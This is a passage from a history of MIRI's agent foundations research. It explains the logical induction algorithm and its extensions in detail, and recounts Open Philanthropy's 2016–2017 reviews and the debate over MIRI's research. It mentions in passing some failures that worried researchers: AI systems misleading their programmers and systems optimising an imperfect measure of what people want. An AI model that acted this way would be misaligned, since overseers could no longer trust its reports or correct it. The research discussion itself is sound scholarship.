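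*MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016) explains that the second agenda was for a relatively pessimistic scenario. General AI might arrive soon, leaving little time for research, and its methods might be no better understood than deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. The 2014 agenda had offered a general theory that would apply to almost any advanced system, while the new one started from the kind of system people were building.

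Several of the new agenda's problems came from the parts of the 2014 agenda that had least to do with logic, including how a system can notice that its training examples leave a question open and how to limit its side effects on the world. Others were new, such as how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. Provability played little part in any of them. At a workshop on the new agenda, participants discussed neural networks that learn by competing with each other, and what goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect measure of what people want. The November 2016 workshop was still about the 2014 agenda.

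## 2016: logical induction

In September 2016, five MIRI researchers proposed a way to reason about facts one hasn't had time to work out, a problem posed in the 2014 agenda. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language. The program receives a slow stream of theorems and revises its probabilities each day. In the long run, it gives many true sentences a high probability well before their proofs arrive, and it assigns reasonable probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

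### Why ordinary probability theory doesn't fit

Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it can be proved in arithmetic, and so can "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ". The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of φ. If φ is false, they must be certain that it is false, by the same argument. Either way, the laws rule out a probability of 10%, the sensible figure for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

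The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed suspending the rule about A and B until someone has proved that A implies B. This makes ignorance possible, but it doesn't determine what probability φ should have in the meantime.

A standard argument for the laws of probability has the same weakness. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that people whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows the 87,653rd digit of π can do this to anyone who doesn't. To be safe from every bookmaker, a person would have to know all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no *fast program* can win unlimited amounts at limited risk.

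### The market, the traders and the criterion

The definition treats probabilities as prices and has three ingredients.

- The **deductive process** is a program that publishes more theorems each day. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The **market** is a computable list of prices. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%.
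- A **trader** is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy (or to sell, if the number is negative) as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial such as n³.

PA leaves some sentences undecided, and shares in these never pay out. The definition therefore uses the value of a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world is any way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true.

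> A trader exploits a market if the trader's possible net worths, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the **logical induction criterion**, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has at most $49.50 at risk before then. Afterwards it gains 50 cents a day without end, so it exploits the market.

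A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ, and a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, the two shares together are worth at least $1 in every plausible world. A trader can see that buying both for 50 cents is profitable without knowing what φ and ψ mean.

Strategies have to be continuous because each day's prices depend on the trades, and the trades depend on the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise has no price at which it stops trading. If its orders instead shrink smoothly to zero as the price nears 50 cents, it makes no trade at 50 cents.

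### How the program sets its prices

The algorithm combines all efficiently computable traders into one large trader, called a trading firm, and then sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

1. **List the traders.** The program goes through all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid strategy in time, it trades nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, and trader number k joins the market on day k.
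2. **Give them budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, the program makes a version that can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It does this by shrinking orders that the version couldn't afford.
3. **Add them up.** The firm makes all these versions' trades at once, scaling down those of trader k with budget b by a factor of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. For trader 3 with a budget of $5, the factor is 1/256. With these weights, the firm's total losses can't exceed $2.
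4. **Set the prices.** On day n, the program looks for prices at which the firm's trades gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. A version of that trader with a large enough budget would make the same trades, so it would also gain without limit. The firm receives a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on everything else, so its gains would be unlimited too. But by step 4, the firm's gains stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

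Step 4 applies Brouwer's theorem to the rule "add to each price the number of shares that the firm would buy at the current prices, but never go below 0 or above 1". This rule is a continuous function from lists of prices to lists of prices, so it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the firm either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. The firm can't make money in any of these cases.

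In an example with one sentence φ and one trader, the trader buys 1.4 − 2p shares at a price of p dollars, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. The rule takes p to p + (1.4 − 2p) = 1.4 − p, capped at 1. The day's price is the fixed point, p = 0.7, where the trader does nothing.

Applying the rule repeatedly wouldn't find this price, because the rule leads from 50 cents to 90 and from 90 back to 50. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the exact prices may be irrational. The program therefore tries lists of fractions one after another until the firm's possible gain is small enough.

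On day 3 the limit is 2⁻³ dollars, or 12.5 cents. At 50 cents the trader would buy 0.4 shares and gain 20 cents if φ is true, so the program rejects that price. At 60 cents it would buy 0.2 shares and either gain 8 cents if φ is true or lose 12 cents if φ is false, so that price is acceptable. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and only prices between roughly 69.84 and 70.07 cents are acceptable.

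A trader that has found a proof of φ might buy one share of φ at any price. The rule then maps every possible price of φ to $1, so the trader pays $1 for a share worth $1 and makes no profit.

Statisticians already knew a similar method called defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster chooses each probability so that a given betting strategy can't profit from it. "Logical Induction" extended the method to all the sentences of a formal language at once, including sentences about the forecasts.

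### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a method of this kind. They built in only two, requiring that a computer can run the method and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and proved that ten others follow. Nearly every proof shows that if the method lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit it.

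The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader that never holds more than one share could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limits also obey the laws of probability, so the limit is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence.

The next result is about assigning high probabilities to theorems early. Doing so eventually is easy, because a program could give every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 when it finds a proof.

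**Provability induction.** If φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … are theorems that an efficient program can list, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows.

The market learns to price provable sentences correctly however long their proofs are. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and running it on input n takes 10ⁿ days. Each sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, and takes almost no time to write down. From some day on, the market therefore prices the nth sentence near $1 by day n, long before the program finishes running. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than 95 cents, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents profit, never risking more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying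 enough of them.

The program does this without built-in understanding of arithmetic. It receives only information such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true" from the deductive process.

Some truths have no pattern that an efficient trader can use. For example, the Ackermann function Ack(n, n) grows far too fast for anyone to calculate digit number Ack(n, n) of π in time. If efficient traders can't find any subset of these digits in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten, the price of "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

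**Calibration.** Among the sentences φₙ that the market prices near 80 cents on day n, the proportion that are true converges to about 80% if it converges at all. Otherwise, it keeps returning to about 80%.

The second case is unavoidable. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and for each group, one unpredictable digit of π decides whether its sentences are all true or all false. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But after a billion true sentences in a row, the record of someone who kept pricing them at 50 cents looks terrible.

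**Self-knowledge.** Statements about the market's prices are statements about a computation, so the market prices them too. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b, then

Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") approaches 1,

and if it lies outside that range, the price of the same statement approaches 0. The result doesn't apply when Pₙ(φₙ) is too close to a or b, but the margin of error can shrink to nothing over time. Christiano's probabilistic truth predicate of 2013 described itself with similar slight imprecision, but no program could compute it. A logical inductor is computable because it obeys the laws of probability only in the limit.

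No computable method can satisfy two of the 17 properties together: obeying the laws of probability in the limit, and becoming certain of every true generalisation about numbers as it checks more cases. The second is closely related to the Gaifman condition, which Campbell-Moore had found missing from the 2013 construction.

### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence χₙ such that

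χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < ½.

If the market prices χₙ at 40 cents on day n, χₙ is true and a share is worth $1. If the price is 60 cents, χₙ is false and a share is worth nothing. Soon after day n, anyone can recalculate that day's price and learn whether χₙ is true. A trader could therefore profit again and again if the price on day n kept missing 50 cents by at least some fixed amount, so Pₙ(χₙ) approaches ½.

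The price can't be 50 cents every day, though, because every χₙ would then be false and a trader could sell a share each day for a sure gain of 50 cents. The price has to be sometimes just below 50 cents and sometimes at or just above it, so close that no efficient trader can tell in advance which. With any other threshold, the price approaches that threshold in the same way, much as in Christiano's 2013 construction.

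The reflective oracles of 2015 randomised when a definite answer would have been contradictory. In logical induction, the prices come from a deterministic calculation and look random only to traders with less computing power than the market.

### How much of the self-trust problem this solves

Let m be some day later than n. A logical inductor's price today matches what it expects its price to be on day m:

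Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

Eₙ is the average according to the prices on day n, and ≈ means that the difference vanishes as n grows. If the market could predict that it would later raise a price, it would raise it now. A stronger theorem, again stated roughly, concerns trust in particular future beliefs:

Pₙ(φₙ, given that Pₘ(φₙ) > p) is at least p, up to a vanishing error.

For example, conditional on later assigning φ a probability above 95%, the market assigns φ at least 95% now. This is the probabilistic counterpart of □P → P, the step from "my future self accepts P" to P. The Löbian obstacle blocks that step for agents that rely on proof. The property is also a version of van Fraassen's rule that allows small errors; the exact rule is contradictory.

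The theorem has to allow for errors because a logical inductor should not trust its later prices in every case. Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on day m will be below ½". If that price is ½ or more, φ is false, so trusting the price would be a mistake. The theorem avoids this by replacing the yes-or-no condition "the later price is above p" with a quantity that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. A logical inductor can therefore trust its future prices in ordinary cases and still distrust them when given which side of a paradoxical threshold they will fall on.

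A logical inductor also develops limited confidence in PA's consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1. But the price of "PA is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, stays strictly between $0 and $1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. If someone keeps proposing inconsistent theories, the market learns to price the nth one as inconsistent by day n, even when its shortest contradiction is far too long to find. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction couldn't do this.

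These results are about beliefs, whereas the Löbian obstacle was about actions, since the agents studied in 2013 had to decide whether to build a successor. A logical inductor makes no decisions, and Garrabrant showed in 2017 that agents using one to predict the results of their actions can still fall into the five-and-ten trap. The trust theorem also concerns the same program running for longer, but a self-improving AI would have to judge a program with a different design.

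Fallenstein had wanted a failure risk below one in 100 billion for each rewrite. The theorem guarantees that the error will eventually be that small, but gives no way to know whether it already is. So the result shows that self-trust is possible without contradiction, which had been in doubt, but it doesn't provide the assurance researchers had wanted.

### Slow, late and too demanding

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It runs more traders each day and searches for prices by brute force. To check one list of prices, it considers every way of labeling the sentences the firm trades as true or false, and 50 unrelated sentences can be labeled in about 10¹⁵ ways. The paper doesn't estimate the total running time, which depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions.

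No faster version could remove the uncertainty about when the guarantees take effect. Suppose a program could calculate, for every threshold below $1, a day after which the price of any provable sentence stays above that threshold. The program could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price at or below one of the thresholds after the corresponding day. The first search would succeed if the sentence is provable, and the second would succeed if it is not, because an unprovable sentence has a limiting price below $1. Since no algorithm can decide provability in PA, no such program exists.

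The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Replacing a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense still leaves a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite amount in that time.

In the long run, however, the criterion is too demanding. The binary digits of π have no known pattern, so a sensible reasoner who hasn't calculated the nth digit would give it a 50% chance of being 1. A logical inductor can't keep doing this on day n as n grows, because a program can calculate the nth digit in time polynomial in n, and an efficient trader can use it to bet on the answer. The price must therefore approach the correct value, 0 or 1. This is why the 10% result needs digits as remote as Ack(n, n). Under this criterion, "recognising a pattern" includes doing every calculation that an efficient trader could do.

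The construction works for any class of traders that a program can list. One could allow only faster traders, such as those whose running time grows in proportion to n, but a market built from these weaker traders has weaker properties.

No one can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). No theorem ensures that it gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could say what would follow if the theorem were false. A logical inductor's answers to such questions may also be reasonable until a proof arrives. An agent that compares actions it won't take needs reliable answers to questions of this kind.

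Garrabrant and colleagues preferred to compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run but which resembles practical methods that combine the forecasts of many models. In the same spirit, they suggested that others choose a narrow subject and some simple traders, find approximate prices with gradient descent (the standard method for training neural networks), and see whether the result learns to respect logical relationships.

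### How researchers received and extended it

A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), followed within a year. An outside review of the work contributed to a larger grant for MIRI in 2017.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey that Critch co-wrote, treats logical inductors as a starting point for a theory of reasoners with limited computing power. It also criticizes the theory for giving no upper limit on what such a reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a given task requires. This criticism is more informative than the praise because Critch was also an author of the 2016 paper. A theory that supplied both could replace any machine learning experiment whose result it predicted.

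The most developed successor replaces beliefs with decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces one choice after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. Before each choice, the agent also estimates its reward. In place of traders there are *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

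- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are not, on average, higher than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the running total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

So the agent may go on ignoring an attractive promise only if it has found that such promises are false.

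Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a known amount x and a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that it can't predict these digits.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises x. It always keeps its promise, so the agent can't go on rejecting it, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x.
2. Another always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Tests of it yield 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true for 0.499 and every other number below ½.
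3. In the long run, the agent's estimate is therefore at least x or ½, whichever is larger.
4. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. It can do so only by nearly always betting when x is below ½ and taking the known amount when x is above ½.

The conditions also cover an option whose reward depends on the agent's own choice. Option 0 gives a reward of ½. Option 1 gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The new agent learns only from the rewards it receives. Option 1 gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent settles on option 0 and expects a reward of ½.

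The agent also handles repeated versions of the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and predicts a $10 reward is right in every test, so the agent can't keep believing that the $10 is worthless. This solution relies on trial and error, which the decision theorists of 2010 had tried to avoid. It suits decisions that come up many times. Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that the agent considers only the current reward and ignores effects on later choices. The solution is less suited to an AI deciding whether to replace itself, because one bad test could prevent it from running another.

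When two of these agents play a game against each other repeatedly, they can settle on any outcome that gives each at least as much as it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can reach mutual cooperation without reading each other's code, but they can also reach mutual defection. Like reflective oracles, the theory allows many equilibria and doesn't determine which one the agents reach.

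This framework deals directly with choice, which full logical induction does not. A sequence of LessWrong posts begun in 2026 tries another route from beliefs to choice, using logical inductors to describe what agents are. Suppose a machine carries out some of an inductor's predictions about its own behaviour. The inductor will learn that certain statements come true whenever it gives them a high probability. The sequence defines actions as statements of this kind, and goals as statements that the inductor considers likely and whose probability depends on its actions. Unlike in game theory, neither has to be written into the model beforehand.

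The other proposal in the sequence concerns the order in which the algorithm lists its traders. Traders near the top have more influence on early prices, and Garrabrant had shown that some orders make an agent take the $5 instead of the $10, which he treated as a failure. The 2026 sequence suggests that such an agent has a built-in preference for the $5, and that the utility function favouring the $10 describes the agent wrongly. One objection is that this counts only the preferences an agent reveals in its behaviour. The reply is that if preferences are a tool for predicting actions, there are no others. But then no stable pattern of behaviour could count as a mistake, and the five-and-ten problem was interesting because the agent fails by the standard its designers gave it.

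Two features of logical inductors make them awkward for this purpose. Their probabilities converge, so if choosing means being uncertain about what one will do, an inductor gradually stops choosing. The algorithm must also eventually run every trader, so it can't model a mind that saves effort by ignoring some possibilities. One proposal in the sequence is to admit only traders that are simple by some measure, which might also remove the requirement to know the digits of π, but the sequence doesn't yet have a version of the criterion that does this.

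## 2016 to 2017: outside reviewers question the link to machine learning

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. To help it decide, Open Philanthropy organised the fullest outside assessment the program has received. It asked four technical advisors to review MIRI's work: Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher at Google Brain. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its grantmaking on AI risk and had attended MIRI's April 2013 workshop, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

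### Which results the reviewers saw

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. All were in highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and four were about logical uncertainty.

| Result | Subject | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that lets a proof assistant trust proofs about its own logic | One |
| "Optimal Predictors", a draft by Kosoy | Approximate answers to questions that take too long to compute | Two |
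| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect which sentences imply which | Two |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Predicting computations whose results arrive very late | Two |
| Logical induction | Probabilities for all mathematical sentences | None |

Two of the four advisors reviewed each written paper. MIRI hadn't yet written up its logical induction result and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation. MIRI considered this result more impressive than its older work.

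Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might produce. It also wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had helped write. As a result, the reviewers saw neither the work on cooperation by proof nor the original paper on reflective oracles. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, had suggested including the solution to the grain of truth problem, which he thought was more likely to impress outsiders than any of the written papers. Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet the other selection criteria.

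### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the outside reviews of the three finished papers, along with reviews by the advisors who agreed to publication.

The HOL paper did best. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and knew of no earlier system that could support arbitrarily many levels of reasoning about its own proofs. But Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried the method on a program that updates itself, or built the working proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need.

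Neither advisor who reviewed the HOL paper expected the underlying problem to matter in practice. One thought that people would train AI systems to reason well and then learn from experience how reliable they were. That advisor still rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, judging its assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than usual but the case for its relevance stronger if they held.

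"Inductive Coherence" describes a program whose probabilities improve the longer it runs. One outside reviewer pointed out that its running time grows doubly exponentially, and suspected that someone who stops it early can't tell how far its answer is from the final one. The same reviewer, who had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, wrote that the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another reviewer wanted natural examples where the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't.

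An advisor raised a more basic objection. The paper's criterion requires a program to eventually recognise certain patterns, but a program that never recognises them could still be safe if it has suitable uncertainty, while one that meets the criterion could assign certainty to claims it hasn't proved. The advisor preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a standard method for programs to learn how valuable each situation is. Researchers had found that Q-learning tends to overestimate these values and had developed a variant that corrects the error. The advisor's objection also applies to logical induction, whose criterion allows any prices on any particular day.

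Reviewers thought least of "Asymptotic Convergence". One estimated that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert could do it in a couple of weeks. The second reviewer also found gaps in the main proof and considered it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power, since the question arises only because computing power is limited. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, later posted clarifications of the proof.

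Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted much of this but showed that one criticism was mistaken. A reviewer had asked why the paper didn't use the simplest standard method, which weights each predictor according to its record. The paper included an example constructed to show why such methods fail. In the example, outcomes come in longer and longer batches, one fair coin decides each whole batch, and the results arrive only when the batch ends. The right forecast for a new batch is 50%, but after a long enough batch of heads, "always heads" has the best record, so the standard method confidently predicts heads.

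Soares agreed that neither of the two papers on probabilities was compelling alone, but he was interested in the conflict between them. The obvious way to make probabilities respect logical relationships interfered with learning from observed frequencies, while the obvious way to do that learning ignored logical relationships. Attempts to combine the two methods led to logical induction. The reviewers may therefore have judged each paper correctly but overlooked the value of considering them together.

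### A smaller grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second judgement "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought a version of the research could be valuable. But they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

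According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisors thought the papers together represented about as much work as an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have been substantially faster. Opinions of the results were generally low, with the HOL paper a clear exception, and reviewers disagreed sharply about Kosoy's draft.

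MIRI had largely predicted the reviewers' response. Before the reviews, Soares estimated the chance that outside reviewers would call each paper "good". He gave "Inductive Coherence" 20%, "Asymptotic Convergence" 8% and the HOL paper 10%. He was right to expect little enthusiasm for the first two, but reviewers liked the HOL paper more than he expected. He also wrote that serious technical flaws would surprise him.

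MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Yudkowsky had explained why in an email before the reviews. He expected any technique people could use in a safe AI to have a simple core, and he expected reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem to think they could have found it themselves. He thought a difficult proof was more likely to mean that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, the difficulty of a result is a poor measure of progress, but outsiders have no easy way to distinguish a simple insight from a trivial one.

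In the end, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for one year. It gave several reasons for funding research it had doubts about:

- Its own assessment might be wrong. Christiano had thought about these questions the longest of the advisors, and he was the most optimistic.
- MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when few others were writing about it.
- MIRI attracted researchers who might not otherwise work on AI risk, and they approached it differently from everyone else.
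- Its new machine learning agenda might turn out better, although Taylor was the only member of staff with much hands-on experience of machine learning.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. The grant was still the largest it had ever received.

### Why Soares still defended the use of logic

The reviewers mainly doubted that advanced AI would reason by proving theorems. Soares agreed that it almost certainly wouldn't. MIRI used logic because mathematicians had already developed it as a language for statements such as "this program outputs 7". MIRI wanted to understand how any system should reason about things it hasn't had time to work out, including its own calculations.

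This differed from Fallenstein's 2013 argument, which based the importance of the Löbian obstacle on the need for formally checked proofs of each rewrite. The newer argument assumes less about future AI, but it also makes the connection between a theorem and a real system harder to trace.

Soares tried to connect the mathematics to machine learning by arguing that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates something that can't work. This isn't always true, because a reasoner with slightly imprecise beliefs about itself may escape Löb's theorem. One advisor thought probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid the problem. Soares agreed, pointing out that people more or less manage to trust themselves, and described logical induction as progress towards making that intuition precise.

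He thought two other disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors'. He expected it to be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI people build first, perhaps as much as the earlier change from hand-written expert systems to deep learning, but no such change happened in the following decade.

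### Dewey's estimate of 10 per cent

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, gave the detailed argument that the grant announcement had left out. He first stated the best case for HRAD that he could reconstruct, which is that advanced AI will have enormous effects and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. On this argument, without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic.

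Dewey accepted most of this, including MIRI's complaints about AIXI and other existing ideals. His doubts were about whether HRAD would supply the missing description. They led to an estimate in three steps:

1. HRAD has perhaps a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI systems.
2. Few AI researchers strongly support it. Together with the first step, this leaves about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build safe AI, if they did little other safety research.
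3. People will do other safety research, and Dewey gave perhaps 75% to something in his preferred area working. That reduces the 20% to about 10%.

If the last two figures were independent, the result would be 20% × 25%, or 5%. A result of 10% is possible only if HRAD is more likely to help when the alternative fails. That fits Dewey's reasoning, because much of his remaining hope for HRAD came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the systems of 2017.

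Dewey questioned whether HRAD would apply to working AI systems. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design, explain or repair one. AIXI was the obvious candidate, but at most it had given two accomplished machine learning researchers some inspiration. One could describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how it fails.

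Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that the work of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl offered better examples of useful theory. These examples show that basic theory can matter a great deal in AI, but not that HRAD would. Another commenter thought Dewey was asking for too much. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource eventually gets it". This helps them avoid errors when many processes share data, though the requirements describe only a small part of the program. HRAD might help in the same limited way.

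The evidence since 2017 mostly supports Dewey. He expected that if HRAD was going to apply to advanced AI, some of its early results should apply to existing systems. Google's 2025 work on reflective oracles is probably the closest example so far, but it concerns an idealised model. Slepnev, whose draft contained the main result on cooperation by proof, commented on Richard Ngo's 2026 retrospective *What just happened?*. He saw little connection between agent foundations and the safety of the AI now in development, though he valued the field as mathematics and philosophy.

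Dewey argued that good basic science should attract at least some outside researchers, even if its style is unfamiliar. He didn't think poor communication explained the lack of outside interest in this research, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately. Other topics MIRI had promoted, such as designing AI that accepts correction, had found supporters at the University of California, Berkeley.

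Dewey also gave the best counterexample, which was MIRI's work on philosophical decision theory. He was fairly sure that this work had greatly advanced the field, yet few professional philosophers supported it. He attributed this to social barriers because the few who had seriously evaluated the work thought well of it. He knew of no similarly favourable judgement of HRAD by AI researchers, but Open Philanthropy received one later that year.

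This step also overlaps with the first. Researchers ignored HRAD partly because they couldn't see how it applied to their systems, and Dewey had already counted that reason.

**Whether other research made it unnecessary.** Dewey preferred an alternative that came largely from Christiano. People would train a system to reason in ways that they demonstrate or approve, instead of only rewarding it for good results. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorse. The system could also check with people in unfamiliar situations or when it was unsure whether they would approve. It wouldn't need to copy human judgement perfectly, because even a crude understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed.

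Dewey called these arguments "pretty loose". Wei Dai thought the approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's had received at least ten times as much online discussion. He also asked how a system restricted to reasoning that people approve could compete with one that uses any technique that works.

Christiano agreed that his approach had received less scrutiny, but he was already writing code for it, which made it easier to criticise usefully. He expected many of its problems to come up for MIRI too. A logical inductor, for example, can learn a rule that works in familiar cases and fails badly in new ones, just as a neural network can. Christiano concluded that researchers should concentrate on the problems both approaches share. Dai thought that if an ideal reasoner has this flaw, researchers should look for a better ideal instead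 of patching the old one.

Later developments only partly support Dewey's third step. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that practical alignment research also helped the three leading AI companies advance capabilities, a drawback that Dewey's comparison didn't include.

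### What MIRI thought it was preventing

Soares thought Dewey had described the basic case for HRAD fairly well, but wanted to change the premise about minor mistakes. He compared these mistakes to a choice that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security flaws decades later. Similarly, a small choice early in an AI's design could make the finished system very hard to align.

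Soares didn't expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought that if a careful team failed, it would most likely be because the system didn't work, or because the team could see it was misaligned but couldn't fix it. This was far from the near-certainty that Fallenstein had wanted in 2013.

Dewey asked for examples of failures that HRAD would prevent. Soares listed several that worried MIRI, including systems that mislead their programmers, but said there was usually no simple match between a research problem and a failure. He expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help prevent many failures at once. That may be how basic science usually helps, but it also meant that nobody could test the agenda by checking whether it had prevented a particular failure.

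Dewey's 10% estimate did not settle how much money HRAD should get. He thought HRAD did less to attract new people than other safety research did, but that few others would fund it. He considered MIRI's size about right and was ambivalent about helping it grow. One reader thought that even a 10% chance that HRAD was essential to humanity's survival would justify employing as many people as were available.

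### A donor's case for MIRI

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, first donated to MIRI in late 2016. He wasn't convinced that its research agenda, or anyone else's, would solve AI safety, and he wanted people to pursue several. Work based on machine learning was attracting plenty of money and mainly lacked researchers. MIRI had people it could hire but had just missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this made the case for MIRI 5 to 20 times stronger for a donor than for a researcher choosing what to work on, though he had little confidence in the number.

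Cotton-Barratt found the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair", because MIRI was trying to state problems that nobody had formulated before, and such problems may be easy to solve once someone has found the right formulation. He was impressed that reflective oracles provide a foundation for game theory, which the reviewers hadn't considered.

One reviewer answered that they had cared about this too, and pointed to passages where the reviewers questioned whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems they were meant for. Cotton-Barratt agreed that he had partly misjudged the review, but the two still disagreed about what to conclude when researchers can't explain clearly why their work is valuable. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its staff had more than once failed to explain an idea to him and then succeeded a year later.

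### Few judges, most of them with ties

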